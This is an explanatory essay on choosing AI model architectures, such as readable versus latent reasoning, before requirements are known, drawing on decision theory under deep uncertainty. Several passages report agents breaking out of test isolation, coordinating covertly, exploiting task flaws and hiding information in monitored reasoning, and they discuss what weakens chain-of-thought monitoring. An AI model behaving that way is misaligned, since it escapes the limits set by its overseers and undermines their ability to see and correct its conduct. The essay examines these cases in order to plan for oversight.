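# Choosing AI system designs when future requirements are unknown

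## Why a design must be chosen before its requirements are known

Developers of AI systems normally have to choose a design before they know all of its requirements. A design is the set of choices that fix how a system works, including its architecture and safeguards. A requirement is something the system must do, withstand or demonstrate to be acceptable. Requirements come from users, law, cost and safety, and some emerge long after the design is chosen. These late requirements cause difficulty because some design choices are expensive or slow to reverse.

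A company about to train a large language model has to decide, among other things, where the model will do its reasoning. Many current models work through a problem in text before they answer or act, and a person or another program can read this text, called the chain of thought. A model can also reason in unwritten internal numerical states, which researchers call latent reasoning. Every language model does some latent reasoning, because producing even one word takes many layers of arithmetic. The architecture determines how much more the model can do, for example by feeding the internal states back into the model in place of written words. Latent reasoning may turn out to be faster or cheaper to run, since a long list of numbers can carry more information than a word. But it would probably reduce monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a model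 is doing or about to do. Written reasoning can omit or misstate what actually led to the answer, but it does give an overseer something to read.

The company has to fix the architecture months before release. By the time the system is released, overseers may want a readable record of every step an agent took, customers may care only about speed and price, and a legislature may have passed a law on record-keeping or dropped the idea. If the law requires readable records and the model reasons mostly in numbers rather than text, a small patch won't supply them, and the company will probably have to train the model again. But the company will have wasted money by requiring text if nobody ever needs to read it.

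Asking customers does not solve this problem. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) observed that a producer has to estimate in advance both what the work will yield and what people will want once it is finished. Consumers rarely order ahead, he argued, mainly because the consumer "does not know what he will want, and how much, and how badly". Knight thought producers had one advantage in that they serve many people, whose individual whims average out. This helps a company forecast total demand for coding assistants, but it helps much less with predicting a single statute, because there is only one event and nothing to average.

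The other estimate, of what the work will yield, is also hard to make for AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) explains that a model's average prediction error in training falls along a fairly regular curve as developers add data, computation and size, but the particular abilities it gains remain highly unpredictable. The paper's example is o3, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions. Previous models had solved 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain difficult for AI for several years. The developer is therefore unsure both what people will require and what the system will be able to do.

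### Four states of knowledge

"Not knowing" covers several different conditions, and a method that suits one of them can mislead in another.

Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. A company that has run thousands of identical chips for years knows roughly what share of them will fail during a training run, so it can budget for spares even though it cannot predict which chips will fail. Knight called everything else "uncertainty", meaning situations so unusual that there is no group of similar instances from which to take a frequency.

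Later writers have divided that remainder into categories. One is ambiguity, in which the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. Suppose a legislature will vote next year on a bill that requires readable records of AI reasoning. Everyone concerned can work out what the bill's passage or failure would mean for the company, but nobody has data on enough similar votes to calculate the probability that it will pass.

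*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the driving forces relate to one another, how probable different values of the key variables are, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of the three is enough, and the choice between written and latent reasoning plausibly involves them all. Researchers can disagree about how things work (whether a chain of thought reflects the computation beneath it), about likelihood (how soon latent reasoning will outperform text), and about value (how much performance a safe society should give up for legibility). More data might eventually settle the first two disagreements, but not the third.

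The last condition is unawareness, in which nobody has thought of the possibility that turns out to matter. Knight saw that risk is calculable, and a business can treat losses as a fixed cost, only when every possible outcome and its probability are known. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) classes unawareness as the extreme form of deep uncertainty, in which analysts know only that they do not know. It deserves its own name here because methods that handle the other conditions fail under it. For example, an analyst who tests a design against a thousand futures still won't learn how it performs in one that nobody thought to include.

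In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board. A specification for such a test would ordinarily require isolation. Few would also have required that the agents be unable to coordinate if the isolation failed. Researchers had discussed collusion between AI systems for years, but a requirement known to others cannot shape a design if it is missing from the designers' own list.

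### Forecasters disagree about the pace of AI

What a model must withstand depends a good deal on how capable AI becomes while the model is in use. Forecasters published several widely differing estimates of this in 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the survey's panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour.

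The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, instead forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again by August.

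The two groups' forecasts of 2028 and 2050 are for different milestones, so a person could accept both. A company might hand all its programming to machines in 2028 and still be decades away from a system that outperforms the best lawyers, accountants and hospital managers at an acceptable price. How quickly the first milestone would lead to the second is a question about causes, the first item in the definition of deep uncertainty.

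A better reason to doubt the probabilities is how much they change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a company that had fixed an architecture on either year's median would have seen that forecast revised within months. Another reason comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median answers from experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and the public were all between three and four hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's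 Mythos model. That is one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that the panel expected progress to be slower than it is.

Companies have to choose a design before they can prove either forecast wrong, and the forecast they plan around considerably affects that choice. A company that takes 2028 seriously will plan for agents that write most of its code and whose work few people can follow except by reading what the agents write down. A company that plans for 2050 might reasonably prioritize low cost.

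Planning only for the middle of the range has a poor record. Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy carefully fitted to a best guess may fail when something unexpected happens, as it generally does. Marchau and colleagues give the example of the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994. Most studies of its future traffic ignored competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferry operators, and twenty years after opening it still carried fewer passengers than its planners had predicted. More careful estimates of the quantities the forecasters did consider would not have prevented the error, because they had left out rivals' responses altogether.

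### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting until the requirements are clear also fails, for a reason that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave in 1980. While a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

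Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could foresee that leaded petrol would be a problem or that cars would pollute the air. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but too much else depended on the car for its design to be changed easily. Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment, which means that people have to change many other technologies to change a mature one.

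Kolt and colleagues argue that by the time anyone understands well what AI systems can do in the world, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They also describe how developers adapt one large model to many uses, which saves money but lets a minor defect spread to all of them. Because these uses depend on the same model, changing its architecture late is expensive for people who had no part in choosing it.

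Collingridge proposed choosing technologies whose errors are easy to find and correct. By his criteria, which Croy quotes, a decision is "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and at low cost, and if the mistake does only small damage that they can undo quickly and at little expense. (In AI safety, the same word usually describes a system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down.) A badly worded content filter easily meets these criteria, since complaints arrive within days and an engineer can rewrite it in an afternoon. An architecture that hides a fault from its overseers and takes months to replace does badly on both discovery and correction.

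Collingridge admitted that correctability costs money, and Croy's main objection is that a designer told to choose the most correctable option cannot decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Collingridge had anticipated this objection, arguing that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how the system will interact with its surroundings. Croy answers that people build technologies to achieve goals, and whether flexibility is worth the cost depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes turn out to be. Mistakes are sometimes trivial, and when a problem is urgent, a less flexible design may be the sensible choice.

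Croy seems right that "always choose the most correctable design" is a bad rule. He proposes instead that developers include some correctable options among those they pursue, and rely on prediction to the extent that it has proved reliable. He contrasts the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990, whose makers could draw on long experience with cars. Today's AI developers are somewhere between the makers of those two cars. They have watched several generations of language models in use and know roughly what retraining costs, even if they cannot list the faults that would lead them to retrain.

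### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief to revise in the light of evidence, will say that the problem is less strange than it sounds, because one can always assign a probability. Anybody who would accept a bet on the record-keeping bill at some odds and refuse it at worse ones has put a number on its chances. On this view, the company should openly assign a probability to each possibility, calculate the expected value of each design, and pick the design with the highest.

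Knight himself conceded much of this. He wrote that a person who faces a single decision turns his opinion into something like "a successes in b trials" and feels towards it as he would towards any other probability. Marchau and colleagues report a further, practical argument from the dispute over climate scenarios. Many researchers hold that the science cannot support reliable probabilities for future climates, but others reply that if experts decline to give numbers, people who know less will supply their own.

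There are good reasons not to rely on assigned probabilities early in a technology's life, though Collingridge went too far in rejecting the Bayesian approach because he thought prediction impossible at that stage. The company, its regulator and its customers may each hold coherent probabilities and still favour different designs. Bayesian theory can guide each party's own choice, but it does not settle whose probabilities they should use together. The probabilities may also be unreliable. *Exploring Deep Uncertainty Approaches for Application in Life Cycle Engineering* (Tegeltija, Oehmen and colleagues, 2018) points out that the usual probabilistic methods in engineering rely on expert judgement, prior experience and collected data, which first-of-a-kind designs lack. Unawareness is a worse problem, because a careful Bayesian can reserve some probability for "something else" but cannot say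 what a design would achieve if it happened, and calculating the expected value requires both figures.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that experts who base their advice on predictions under deep uncertainty can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Developers can still use probabilities, but this is a reason to check whether they would choose the same design if they used someone else's probabilities.

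Such checking takes time and money, and many design choices, such as the colour of the chat window, do not merit it. Marchau and colleagues recommend methods for deep uncertainty when the uncertainty really is deep, many options are open, and the system is too complex for experts to connect a choice with its results by intuition. A model's architecture plausibly meets all three conditions.

When the effort is worthwhile, the developer first separates its commitments from the choices it can easily undo, and writes down its assumptions and the futures it may face. It then compares designs using rules that don't need agreed probabilities, and stress-tests the promising ones over many futures. Next, it works out what the freedom to choose later is worth, keeps some alternatives available, and decides in advance what evidence would make it change course. Last, it considers when to settle on a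 common standard with other developers. Past engineering decisions and the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and hidden reasoning each offer a check on this procedure.

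## Setting up the choice: commitments, assumptions and futures

Suppose a company is considering three designs for how its next model will reason. Design A reasons in readable text. Design B relies mostly on latent reasoning, running internal loops many times before it writes anything, and is cheaper to run. Design C uses the same loops but can run at most a small, fixed number of them before it has to write something.

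Before comparing designs, the company has to set up the problem in four steps. It grades its choices by how hard they are to reverse, writes down what each design assumes, lists where new requirements could come from, and arranges the results in a single scheme. If these lists are careless, they can determine the choice before the company compares any designs.

### Grading choices by how hard they are to reverse

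A design combines many choices. A developer can undo some of them in a day, but others take years. The times in this table are rough, illustrative estimates for a large developer, and a real company would use its own.

| Choice | What reversing it involves | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) | Edit the text and rerun the tests | Hours to days |
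| External filter (a separate program that checks what goes in or comes out) | Retrain or replace the filter | Days to weeks |
| Post-training (later training that shapes behaviour) | Start again from the saved base model and repeat the safety tests | Weeks to months |
| Pretraining data | Train a new base model, then repeat post-training | Several months |
| Architecture | Do all of that, and rewrite the software that trains and runs the model | Several months to over a year |
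| Custom chips | Design, manufacture and install new ones | Years |
| Published interface | Change the code, then wait for customers to change theirs | Months to years |

Most of the order follows from which parts of the design depend on others. The company can change the system prompt without changing the rest of the design, but if it changes the pretraining data, it has to repeat nearly everything that came after. A new architecture may also run badly on chips designed for the old one.

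Past spending makes reversal harder still. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It observes that investment on the scale of today's leading models requires commitments that are "costly to modify", and that switching to another way of building AI could strand those investments. Switching is also harder because companies and universities have trained a large workforce in the current methods.

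The interface is unusual because an engineer can change it in a day, but most of the burden falls on other people. Suppose Design A's interface gives customers the model's reasoning, and some of them build auditing tools that read it. Switching to Design B then breaks those tools, so the switch is more disruptive than the architecture alone would suggest. This is a small-scale example of the entrenchment Collingridge described.

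A choice can also be much harder to reverse in one direction than in the other. A developer who leaves hazardous biology papers out of the pretraining data can add them in later training, but a developer who includes them can't easily remove what the model learned from them. Shah and colleagues say that unlearning, which means removing a dangerous capability from a trained model, would be ideal but "has so far remained elusive technically". A developer who is unsure about such material therefore has a reason to start without it, provided the model can still do its legitimate work.

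Easy reversal is sometimes a drawback. If Design C's cap is a number in a configuration file, an engineer who wants a better benchmark score can raise it in an afternoon, and a few such changes would leave the company running something close to Design B. The company should be able to change a safeguard deliberately without letting one person change it quietly.

Choices near the top of the table need little planning because the company can try one and see how it works. The choices that are slow to change are the company's commitments, and they are the reason to take the remaining steps.

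### Assumption-Based Planning

While helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead, RAND developed a method for examining a plan's assumptions. The Army had been projecting current trends forward, but this approach lost its value as the Cold War ended. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) started instead from an existing plan and asked what would have to be true for it to make sense.

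They define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies a plan, whether or not anyone regards it as doubtful. It is "important" if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. Dewar's 2002 book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls such assumptions "load-bearing" instead. That term is better, because an assumption can concern something important without the plan depending on it. For example, the Army assumed it would fight alongside other countries' forces and had spent heavily to prepare for it, but its operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone on some occasion. Its proposed doctrine did depend on American long-range weapons being effective, so that assumption was load-bearing.

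An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning horizon, the furthest date the planners consider. The dangerous assumptions are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and planners often fail to write them down. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's proposed doctrine, eight of them unstated in the documents. Among the examples they published, they judged only the unstated ones to be arguably load-bearing.

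To find unstated assumptions, they recommend looking for statements that reflect a real choice. An analyst learns little from an army's promise to produce soldiers of the highest quality, because no army would plan to do otherwise. A decision to emphasise attack over defence is more useful, because the analyst can ask what sort of world would make it right. Similarly, a company reveals far more about its assumptions by saying "our model will reason in text" than by saying "our model will be safe and helpful". Dewar also suggests showing outsiders the list and telling them it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of, because someone will often add one that seems obvious.

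Planners can then take shaping actions to influence whether a dangerous assumption holds, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. Dewar illustrates the difference with a person who plans to drive an unreliable car to a restaurant. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. Planners also choose signposts to warn them that an assumption is weakening.

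For the three designs, the exercise might go as follows. Design A assumes that the text will keep revealing what the model is doing. One shaping action is to keep the program that monitors the text from influencing training, because Shah and colleagues warn that a model may otherwise learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. A hedging action is to build checks on the agent's actions and permissions that would still work if the text became useless. Design B assumes that nobody with the power to require a readable record will want one. The company has little influence over that, so it has more reason to hedge, for example by keeping the data and software it would need to train a text-reasoning version. Design C assumes that a few loops will save a worthwhile amount of money without being able to conceal anything serious. The company can at least test both claims on a small model before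 committing.

The company does not have to take all of these actions at once. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the action would take. An action can wait if the warning would leave enough time to complete it. Without warning, it can wait only if the company could carry it out quickly after the failure. A bill on record-keeping may spend a year in a legislature, which might be long enough to train a replacement for Design B. The text in Design A might stop being informative without anyone noticing, so there is a stronger case for building the other checks now.

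Hedging can interfere with shaping. Dewar and colleagues point out that someone who meets a wild animal should stand still and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may provoke the attack. Similarly, a developer that urges the whole industry to keep reasoning readable could undermine its own campaign by visibly preparing to sell Design B.

The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed that it would be prudent to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. Dewar judged that the company was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised. This is one anecdote from one of the people who developed the method. Still, listing assumptions costs very little compared with a training run, so it is worth doing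 even if it prevents only a few surprises.

### Google DeepMind's stated assumptions

Shah and colleagues list the five core assumptions behind their safety plan and explain what they do because of each one, so an outsider can do much of the exercise on a real plan.

| Assumption | What the plan does because of it |
|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Concentrates on safety methods that suit the way developers build models now |
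| AI ability does not stop at the human level | Uses AI to help people oversee AI |
| Timelines are uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Favours safeguards that developers can quickly add to existing training |
| AI research may speed itself up | Prepares to give AI more of the safety work, because people may have little time to react |
| Ability grows without large jumps relative to computation, data and research effort | Tests safeguards as ability grows, and leaves much more capable systems for later |

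They use "current paradigm" to mean AI that relies on growing computation and data, on learning and search, and on better algorithms for using them. They assume this paradigm will continue, but they also consider two ways the assumption could fail, with different consequences for their work. If progress within the paradigm stalled, much of their research would become less relevant, but severe risks would shrink too. If a different paradigm replaced it, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate.

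They judge a break unlikely through 2030. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and an analysis they cite found that a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030. A rival paradigm would also start with less money and fewer trained people. They concede that rising costs strengthen the incentive to look for something cheaper.

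Design B is attractive because it is cheap, and it would not violate the assumption. A looped model that learns from vast amounts of data still belongs to the paradigm as Shah and colleagues define it, so all five assumptions could hold even if readable reasoning disappeared. Elsewhere in the paper, they expect a model's chain of thought to be reasonably legible by default because the model learned from so much human writing, but they add that latent reasoning might perform considerably better. A company choosing Design A probably depends more on this default legibility than on any of the five assumptions.

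A company that adopted Design B would also have to be careful about borrowing DeepMind's plan. Shah and colleagues leave "goal drift", in which a model's goals change as it reasons, for future work. They justify this partly by arguing that current architectures can do only a limited amount of step-by-step reasoning, and that stronger forms may not arise "without significant architectural innovation". Internal loops are plausibly such an innovation, since they let a model do more steps in sequence, so this justification might not hold for Design B.

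### Where new requirements come from

New requirements for AI systems come mainly from changes in capability, misuse, oversight, cost and law, all of which have changed since the start of 2025.

Capability matters because more capable models can do longer pieces of work, which are harder to check. METR's 2026 result for the Mythos preview implies that a reviewer may have to judge work that would have taken an expert most of an afternoon. The same progress can also enable misuse. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that models might soon be capable of cyberattacks, because AI had already found at least one new vulnerability in real software. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Criminals would value the same skill, so companies now have to control who can use it.

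Research results sometimes give overseers a reason to add requirements. Shah and colleagues cite experiments that Baker and colleagues published in 2025, in which agents often wrote openly about exploiting flaws in their assigned tasks. A monitor that read the agents' chain of thought caught this exploitation significantly better than one that saw only their actions. That result gives overseers a good argument for requiring readable text.

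Cost requirements can change suddenly when a competitor lowers its prices. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that cost customers far less to use than OpenAI's o1. Legal requirements usually change more slowly. In August 2025 the European Union's AI Act began to require providers of new general-purpose models to document their main design choices, including the reasons and assumptions behind them. This rule gives a company another use for its list of assumptions, but it does not require a readable record of a model's reasoning.

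Dewar and colleagues advise planners to list changes that could happen, because analysts easily slip into predicting what will happen. They also warn planners against dismissing a change as irrelevant to their own industry. They say Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch but regarded it as a curiosity, and lost their dominance of the market to Japanese firms.

No company can design for everything on such a list. Shah and colleagues either work on a risk now or defer it until there is more evidence, since safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a dangerous ability will arise. They rule out waiting to observe harms that would significantly damage humanity. The grading of choices also suggests that deferring a requirement does little harm only if the company can still meet it later, which a decision about architecture may prevent.

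### Arranging the problem: XLRM

Lempert and colleagues use a scheme called XLRM to keep the parts of such a problem separate. For the three designs, it might look like this:

- X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which the company does not control. They include how much customers care about price, whether anyone requires readable reasoning, and whether text continues to reveal what a model is doing.
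- L stands for levers, the choices open to the company. These are Designs A, B and C, together with the safeguards around them.
- R stands for relationships, which connect the levers and uncertainties to results. One relationship is how much money each extra loop saves, and another is how an overseer's chance of catching misbehaviour depends on the text.
- M stands for measures of success, such as running cost, performance on realistic tasks, the share of misbehaviour that overseers catch, and the cost of changing the design later.

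A future is one combination of the uncertainties, and three futures are enough to begin with. In future 1, cost decides which products succeed and nobody requires readable reasoning. In future 2, a law, large customers or an insurer requires readable reasoning. In future 3, models still write text, but the text no longer reveals what they do. The company can score each design in each future and then apply a decision rule.

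The three futures come from assumptions that might fail. Future 1 undermines Design A if the company assumed that customers would pay extra for text. Future 2 undermines Design B. Future 3 removes the main reason for choosing A and also weakens the case for C, because C's cap is useful partly for making the model write down its reasoning.

Future 3 doesn't fit neatly under X because the company could help bring it about. Shah and colleagues report that models can start hiding information in their reasoning during training if developers monitor that reasoning and penalise what they find. Paraphrasing the reasoning defeats simple codes but is not enough when the incentive to hide is strong. The company's own training methods, which belong under L, therefore partly determine whether the reasoning stays informative.

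The relationships are also uncertain. Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, describes a similar division in control theory between a system, its environment, the inputs a person can control and the outputs they want. He notes that the decision-maker may not know the laws that govern the system. For example, it is still unclear whether training models to reason makes their written reasoning more or less faithful. R should therefore include competing versions of such a relationship, not just the one the company's engineers prefer.

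Three futures leave out many combinations. If *n* assumptions can each hold or fail, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in which at least one fails, so ten assumptions produce 1,023. Dewar and colleagues recommend considering each failure alone unless a particular combination clearly needs attention. They report that in business planning, more than six alternative worlds become unwieldy, while fewer than three suggest a lack of imagination. Computers can simulate many more, but even when working by hand, the company should probably consider futures 2 and 3 together, in which a law requires a readable record that is no longer informative.

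### Common faults

A company with a favourite design often adds alternatives only for appearances. One sign is that nobody has built a small version of the alternatives or estimated what they would cost. Another is that the favourite comes out best in every future. It helps to ask its supporters to describe a future in which they would choose something else. If they can't, the choice may be easy, but they probably haven't looked very hard.

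Futures that differ only in speed are especially tempting in AI because so much of the public argument is about dates. A planning team might write three futures, with AGI arriving in 2028, 2035 or 2050 and everything else the same. The team can spot the problem when the designs rank in the same order in every future. Speed does matter when it determines whether the company has time to retrain a model, but then the team should also describe what forces the company to retrain. Starting from a failed assumption avoids the problem. Dewar says scenarios made this way are automatically relevant to the organisation's plans, whereas those written by outside consultants are often well researched but hard to connect with any decision.

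Companies also fail to treat a default as a decision. If all of a developer's earlier models reasoned in text, the developer may approve Design A without listing its assumptions, while the supporters of Design B have to defend theirs. A sign of this is that no one can say who chose the default, when they chose it or what would make them reconsider. Dewar and colleagues think the greatest danger comes from judgements that an organisation has come to treat as "facts". Dewar thinks success can make this worse, because people forget the assumptions behind a plan that worked and build them into standard procedures. The remedy is to list the default as a candidate and ask the same questions about it as about the others.

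The measures can favour one design too. A team that counts only the cost per answer will choose B, and one that counts the share of reasoning in readable text will choose A. Design A would still get full marks on the second measure in future 3, when its text is useless. The clearest sign of a biased measure is a score that stays high while the design fails at its purpose. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring both the safety gained from legible reasoning and the performance lost, on realistic tasks and in conditions as close as possible to actual use. To measure safety, the company could plant known misbehaviour in test runs of all three designs and count how much of it overseers catch by any available means. Design B might do better than its critics expect if checks on its actions work well, and Design A's text would count in its favour only if overseers could learn something from it.

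## Choosing without agreed probabilities

A decision rule is a method for choosing a design based on how each one scores in each future. The rules below work even if people can't agree on how likely each future is. The scores in this table are made up. They run from 0 to 100 and combine running cost, performance, oversight and the other measures of success into one number.

| Design | Future 1: price decides | Future 2: someone requires readable reasoning | Future 3: text no longer reveals what models do |
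|---|---|---|---|
| A: readable text | 60 | 90 | 25 |
| B: mostly latent reasoning | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| C: a few capped loops | 65 | 45 | 40 |

The company should first discard any design that another design beats in every future. This step eliminates no designs here, because each one beats every other in at least one future. Every design risks a poor result in at least one future, and the company's decision rule determines which risk it takes.

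### Rules that need only the scores

The simplest rule, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives every future equal weight. If s(d, f) is the score of design d in future f, and there are n futures, the company picks the design with the highest average score, [s(d, 1) + … + s(d, n)] / n. The averages are about 58 for A, 60 for B and 50 for C, so the company builds B. The argument for the rule is that a company should treat futures alike if it has no reason to think one is more likely than another.

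The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the maximin rule, which picks the design whose worst score, min s(d, f), is highest. The worst scores are 25 for A, 20 for B and 40 for C, so the company builds C. It gives up the chance of scoring 90 or 100 but is guaranteed at least 40, provided that one of the three futures happens.

Maximin can be absurdly cautious. If one design scores 0 in one future and 100 in another, and a rival scores 1 in both, maximin requires the rival, and would still require it if the 100 became a million. The economist Leonid Hurwicz offered a compromise in February 1951, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. The company chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 for the best score, gives the rest of the weight to the worst score, and picks the design with the highest total:

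α × max s(d, f) + (1 − α) × min s(d, f)

For the three designs this comes to 25 + 65α for A, 20 + 80α for B and 40 + 25α for C. C scores highest when α is below about 0.36 and B scores highest when it is above that, so A is never the best choice. To find its own α, the company can imagine a design that scores 0 in one future and 100 in another, and ask what guaranteed score would be just as good. If the answer is 30, its α is 0.3 and it should build C, whereas an answer of 40 means it should build B.

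The statistician Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule compares each design's score with the best score available in each future. The regret of design d in future f is the difference between the two, best(f) − s(d, f). The company picks the design whose largest regret across all futures is smallest.

| Design | Regret in future 1 | Regret in future 2 | Regret in future 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
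| A | 40 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| C | 35 | 45 | 20 | 45 |

The company now builds A. In the earlier case, where maximin selected a guaranteed 1 over a chance of 100, the maximum regret is 1 for the riskier design and 99 for the safer one. Savage's rule therefore selects the riskier design, as most people would expect.

The same scores can therefore lead people to choose any of the three designs, depending on which of the four rules they use. People who disagree about whether to build A or B may agree on all the facts and differ only on which rule to use.

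### Rules that need a threshold or a range of probabilities

A company can also accept any design that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, which the social scientist Herbert Simon called satisficing. It sets a threshold t and keeps every design for which s(d, f) ≥ t in every future. With a threshold of 40, only C qualifies. With 25, both A and C qualify. With 50, none do, so the company has to lower the threshold or invent a new design.

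The threshold should come from outside the table, for instance from a contract or from the point at which the company would run out of money. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply the Boston area. The analysts required at least a 95% chance of meeting water demand in any year, then worked out which changes in rainfall and temperature would make the existing reservoirs fall short. A threshold with a plain meaning like this is much easier to defend than a cutoff of 40 points instead of 39.

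Sometimes people know something about the probabilities but not enough to settle on one set. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986, published as a journal article in 1989) begins with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single set of probabilities can explain this, because these people would have to think red and black each less than 50% likely in the second urn, and the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

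Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that a person considers a whole set of probabilities for the second urn and values each bet by the lowest expected result in the set. If the share of red balls could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a $100 bet on either colour is worth $30 at worst, compared with $50 for the first urn. As a formula, if P is the set of probabilities, the company picks the design with the highest value of

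min over p in P of [p(1) × s(d, 1) + … + p(n) × s(d, n)]

Suppose three departments each give a 60% chance to the future that worries them most and 20% to each of the other two. Finance worries most about future 1, the safety team about future 2, and the research team about future 3.

| Design | Expected score: finance | Expected score: safety | Expected score: research | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
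| A | 59 | 71 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 76 | 44 | 60 | 44 |
| C | 56 | 48 | 46 | 46 |

C narrowly comes first, but the result depends on how much the departments disagree. If discussion brought them close enough that each gave every future at least 23%, A would lead. At 30%, B would. When the set contains every possible probability, the rule becomes maximin, and when it shrinks to one third for each future, it becomes equal weights. The company therefore benefits from reducing disagreement under this rule, which it can't do under maximin. However, someone has to decide whose probabilities belong in the set, and a single extreme opinion can determine the result.

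Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which preferences amount to following the rule. They depart from standard theory mainly by weakening an axiom called independence. The standard axiom requires a person who prefers one option to another to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. They require this only when the third option gives the same result in every future. The weaker axiom allows for hedging, because a third option whose results vary may make up for the weaknesses of one option but not the other. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

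### Info-gap and its starting estimate

In Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory, which engineers and conservation biologists have used, a company starts with a best estimate and works out how wrong it could be before a design became unacceptable. Let û be the estimate of an uncertain quantity u, and t the minimum score the company requires. The robustness of a design d is the largest distance h such that its score s(d, u) is at least t for every u within h of û. The company picks the most robust design.

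For example, leave future 3 aside and let u be the share of customers who insist on readable reasoning. A design's average score weights its future 2 score by u and its future 1 score by 1 − u. The company requires an average of at least 66. B reaches this when u is at most 42.5%, A reaches it when u is at least 20%, and C can't reach it at any u. If the company estimates u at 25%, the estimate can be off by 17.5 percentage points before B falls below 66, but by only 5 before A does, so the company builds B. If it estimates u at 40%, the margins are 20 points for A and 2.5 for B, so it builds A.

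Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap theory, objects that under severe uncertainty the estimate is likely to be badly wrong, so an analysis that works outwards from it may be badly wrong too. He has called info-gap "voodoo decision theory" and argues that it is just maximin under another name.

Ben-Haim replies that info-gap is a form of satisficing, because it asks for an adequate result rather than the best one. He adds that a true worst-case analysis would have to cover the whole range of uncertainty, which often has no limit, so the worst case would be unboundedly bad. Supporters also say that the estimate is the best information available, and that knowing how much error a design can tolerate is useful.

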